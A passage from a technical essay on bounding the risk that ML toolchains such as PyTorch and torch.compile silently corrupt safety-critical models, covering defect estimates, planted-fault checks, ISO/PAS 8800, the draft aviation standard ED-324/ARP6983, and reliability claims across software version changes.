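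The range for c is close to the range from the 60 planted faults. The upper end for N is a judgement because discovery curves and overlap estimates don't provide an upper limit.

With every factor at its lowest value, the bound is about 0.00013. With every factor at its highest, N × q × c is 10, so the probability that the tools harm the release is capped at 1, and the bound is 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. The four factors are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If each range describes a log-normal distribution and the factors are independent, the 90% range for the bound is 0.0015 to 0.16. The median is still 0.02, but the mean is about 0.043 because the high values are much further from 0.02 than the low ones. Engineers who believe these ranges should use the mean for the next release.

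N and q account for three quarters of the uncertainty, so it would seem sensible to study them next. The same calculation shows what the carmaker would gain from better information:

| What the carmaker learns | 90% range for the bound |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.0015 to 0.16 |
| N is exactly 200 | 0.0025 to 0.13 |
| q is exactly 0.01 | 0.0025 to 0.13 |
| c is exactly 0.1 | 0.0016 to 0.16 |
| m is exactly 0.1 | 0.0019 to 0.10 |
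| m is at most 0.02 | At most 0.02 |

Learning m lowers the top of the range the most. In the worst cases, the tools have almost certainly harmed the release whether N is 1,000 or 5,000, so only the checks can still keep a corruption from going uncaught.

Evidence about q is also hard to collect. Suppose the carmaker rebuilds the detector on old versions of torch.compile that contain the 116 bugs Li and colleagues collected, and finds that the detector triggers one of them. The estimate of q is then 0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0002 to 0.047. This takes a lot of work, and the interval is wider than the range the engineers started with. By contrast, a trial in which the checks catch all 149 planted faults would be enough to put an upper limit of 0.02 on m, provided the faults are realistic.

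### An argument from defects and an argument from checks

The carmaker could base the tool claim mainly on defect estimates. It would argue that its version of PyTorch has no more than about 1,000 silent defects, that the detector triggers few of them, and that few of those do harm. With the ranges above, it could be 95% confident that the bound is at most 0.16. The pessimistic formula from Bishop and colleagues, which treats corruption as certain if the engineers are wrong, then gives 0.05 + 0.16 − 0.008, or about 0.20.

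An assessor would struggle to refute the figure for N, because doing so could require finding more than 1,000 defects. But the carmaker can't demonstrate it either. If an AI system reports 80 new defects next month, the carmaker can say that they were among the 1,000, and the assessor can't check this. The value of q is easier to challenge, because the assessor only has to find one operator or data type in the detector that hardly anyone else uses.

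Alternatively, the carmaker could leave N out and claim that its checks would miss at most 2% of harmful corruptions, whatever the tools did. With 95% confidence in that claim, the pessimistic total is 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.001, or about 0.07. If the carmaker planted 228 faults instead of 149 and again caught them all, the confidence would rise to 99% and the total would fall to about 0.03.

An assessor can test this second argument in a few weeks by planting 20 harmful faults of their own choosing, including a half-frozen network like Simon's, and asking the team to run its usual checks. If m is 0.02, the chance that the checks miss three or more is below 1%, so three misses would be strong evidence against the claim. The assessor could also object that the carmaker's planted faults were too easy to catch. That objection also applies to the argument from defects, which relies on planted faults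 for c.

Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA have published an argument that relies on output checks. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off, which no on-board sensor can measure. On test data not used in training, its average error must be below 3% of the maximum take-off weight. There must also be enough test data to be 99% sure that the average error in service is within 5% of the test result, so at most 3.15% of the maximum take-off weight.

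The rule for deployment is stricter. The program on the aircraft must match the trained model's output bit for bit, and the team tests it on two computers with different processors and compilers. A single wrong bit on one input would refute the claim that the program matches the model. The accuracy requirement is much harder to refute, because a training defect could cause most of its errors on kinds of flight that are rare in the test data.

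### What current rules ask for

ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, has separate subclauses on confidence in AI development frameworks, on other tools that support the AI safety lifecycle, and on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. It gives principles for an argument that each project has to make itself. ISO explains in the introduction that uses of AI are too varied, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements that would achieve an acceptably low residual risk. A carmaker that wants to use 0.02 as its target therefore has to justify that number.

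ISO adapted the idea of framework confidence from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a general report on AI in safety functions. ISO and IEC have been working on a follow-up technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The carmaker should check which parts of the specification are in force before citing it as a requirement.

The aviation industry is still writing its own standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European working group's web page, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides by the joint committee, gave an earlier target of June 2026. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled data and don't change after deployment, and it will exclude the two most critical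 of aviation's assurance levels, A and B.

The draft places a precise description of the model between training and deployment. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) shows how engineers can use this description to set an error budget. Suppose a requirement limits the average error to 3%, and the trained model's is 2.8%. If no output of the deployed program differs from the trained model's by more than 0.2 percentage points, the average error on the same data can't exceed 3%. A compiler defect that stays within this budget can't cause the model to fail the requirement. The alternative is to copy the training framework's arithmetic exactly, including the order of additions and every rounding step. Valot and colleagues call this very costly, and the work is valid for only one version of the framework.

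All of this concerns deployment, and the committee's slides don't mention qualifying the framework that trains the model. Training is harder to control, as EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, acknowledged in a 2021 report. Unlike in compilation, EASA wrote, "the whole training process influences the output" (quoted in Aviation Today, 2021). The closest thing to a rule is in a conference paper by EASA (2026). Tools may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their outputs, but tools relied on without such verification should be qualified according to the risk. EASA wrote this about AI-based tools that aviation organisations use, so applying it to PyTorch is an extension, although ISO 26262 follows much the same logic for TCL1.

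The argument from defects is hard to make under aviation rules. The committee's slides describe a deployed model as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, with no probability in between. Daniels and Tudor also quote a passage explaining that one standard, evidently DO-178C, gives no guidance on predicting reliability from defect detection rates because the methods available at the time did not give trustworthy results.

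### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can find most of the weaknesses in a tool claim with five questions:

| Question | An answer that fails | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Which version? | "The latest stable PyTorch." | The evidence applies to one build with particular settings, libraries and drivers |
| Whose usage? | "Millions of people use it." | Hardly any of them may use 8-bit numbers on the vehicle's chip |
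| Who would have noticed? | "Users would have complained." | Someone whose detector is slightly worse at dusk will probably blame the data |
| Which oracle? | "A million tests ran without a crash." | A silent defect doesn't cause a crash |
| What did you count twice? | "Nothing. We multiplied all the evidence together." | Several pieces of evidence may cover the same factor |

Double counting is the easiest of these mistakes to overlook. For example, a record of 230 releases without a harmful corruption already reflects N, q and c, so a team that multiplies the resulting bound of 0.02 by a c of 0.1 gets a figure ten times too low. Multiplying by m is valid only if the record includes corruptions that the other projects' own checks caught, because a record that leaves them out already reflects those checks.

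The reviewer should also question assumptions described as "conservative", because Salako and Muhammad point out that whether an assumption is conservative depends on the claim. The starting beliefs that give the worst case for surviving the next 1,000 runs differ from those that give the worst case for an upper limit on the failure probability. If a team borrows "conservative" assumptions from another project's argument, they may therefore be optimistic for the team's own claim.

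### When the estimate lapses

Most changes invalidate only part of the evidence:

| Change | What the carmaker has to redo | What it may be able to keep |
|---|---|---|
| New PyTorch release | Estimates of N and q, and the checks on training and the compiled build | Requirements, test images and the reference interpreter |
| New compiler flag | q for the compiler, and all comparisons with the compiled build | Evidence about training |
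| New chip in the vehicle | The same, and the tolerance for rounding | Evidence about training |
| Retraining on new data | Checks on gradients, updates and accuracy | Evidence about the deployed code, if the code is unchanged |

The helicopter network's parameters are stored separately from the program so that it can be retrained without new code. Even then, new parameters can result in inputs that the old code has never had before. The carmaker also has to watch for changes in its own code, not just in the tools. The XLA bug harmed Claude's answers only after Anthropic had changed its own code for choosing words.

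An estimate for one PyTorch release can be applied to the next only with an allowance for the chance that the new release is worse. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) derives this allowance from the engineers' confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. In the most pessimistic case, the new version is exactly as bad as the old one if the engineers are right and always fails if they are wrong. The formula from Bishop and colleagues therefore applies again, with the old version's failure probability as the bound. If that probability is 0.02 per release, the result is again 0.118 at 90% confidence, and 0.51 at 50% confidence. Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious value when developers only fix bugs, since a fix is more likely to help than to do harm. A PyTorch release also adds features,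 so even 50% could be too high for the code that a particular project uses.

The figure improves quickly as releases with the new version succeed. After ten without a failure, the same method gives about 0.024 at 90% confidence. But a carmaker with four releases a year would need two and a half years to make ten, and would probably have changed PyTorch versions again by then. The figure also never falls below 0.02, however many releases succeed, because the engineers have claimed only that the new version is no worse than the old one.

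A more surprising result concerns engineers who are certain that the new version is no worse. They might describe their beliefs about the old version's failure probability with a full distribution, use the same distribution for the new version, and regard that as cautious. Littlewood and colleagues show that it is optimistic. In one of their examples, the old version's failure probability averages about 0.001:

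| Failure-free demands on the new version | Expected failure probability, worst case | Expected failure probability, reusing the old distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.00047 |
| 10,000 | 0.00014 | 0.000083 |
| 100,000 | 0.000026 | 0.0000089 |

This happens because testing quickly rules out high failure probabilities but not low ones. If the old version failed once in 1,000 demands, a new version that fails equally often would almost certainly fail at least once in 10,000 test demands. A better version that fails once in 10,000 demands has more than a one in three chance of passing the same tests. An improvement can therefore make a fault cause failures so rarely that testing often misses it.

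Doubt about whether a new version is an improvement means that much more testing is needed. With 90% confidence that the new version is no worse, Littlewood and colleagues need 100,000 failure-free demands to support a failure probability of about 0.00011. The ordinary zero-failure formula at 99% confidence requires about 40,000 for the same probability. A carmaker can't collect that many releases for any version of PyTorch, but it can rerun its output checks on each new build before installing it in a vehicle.
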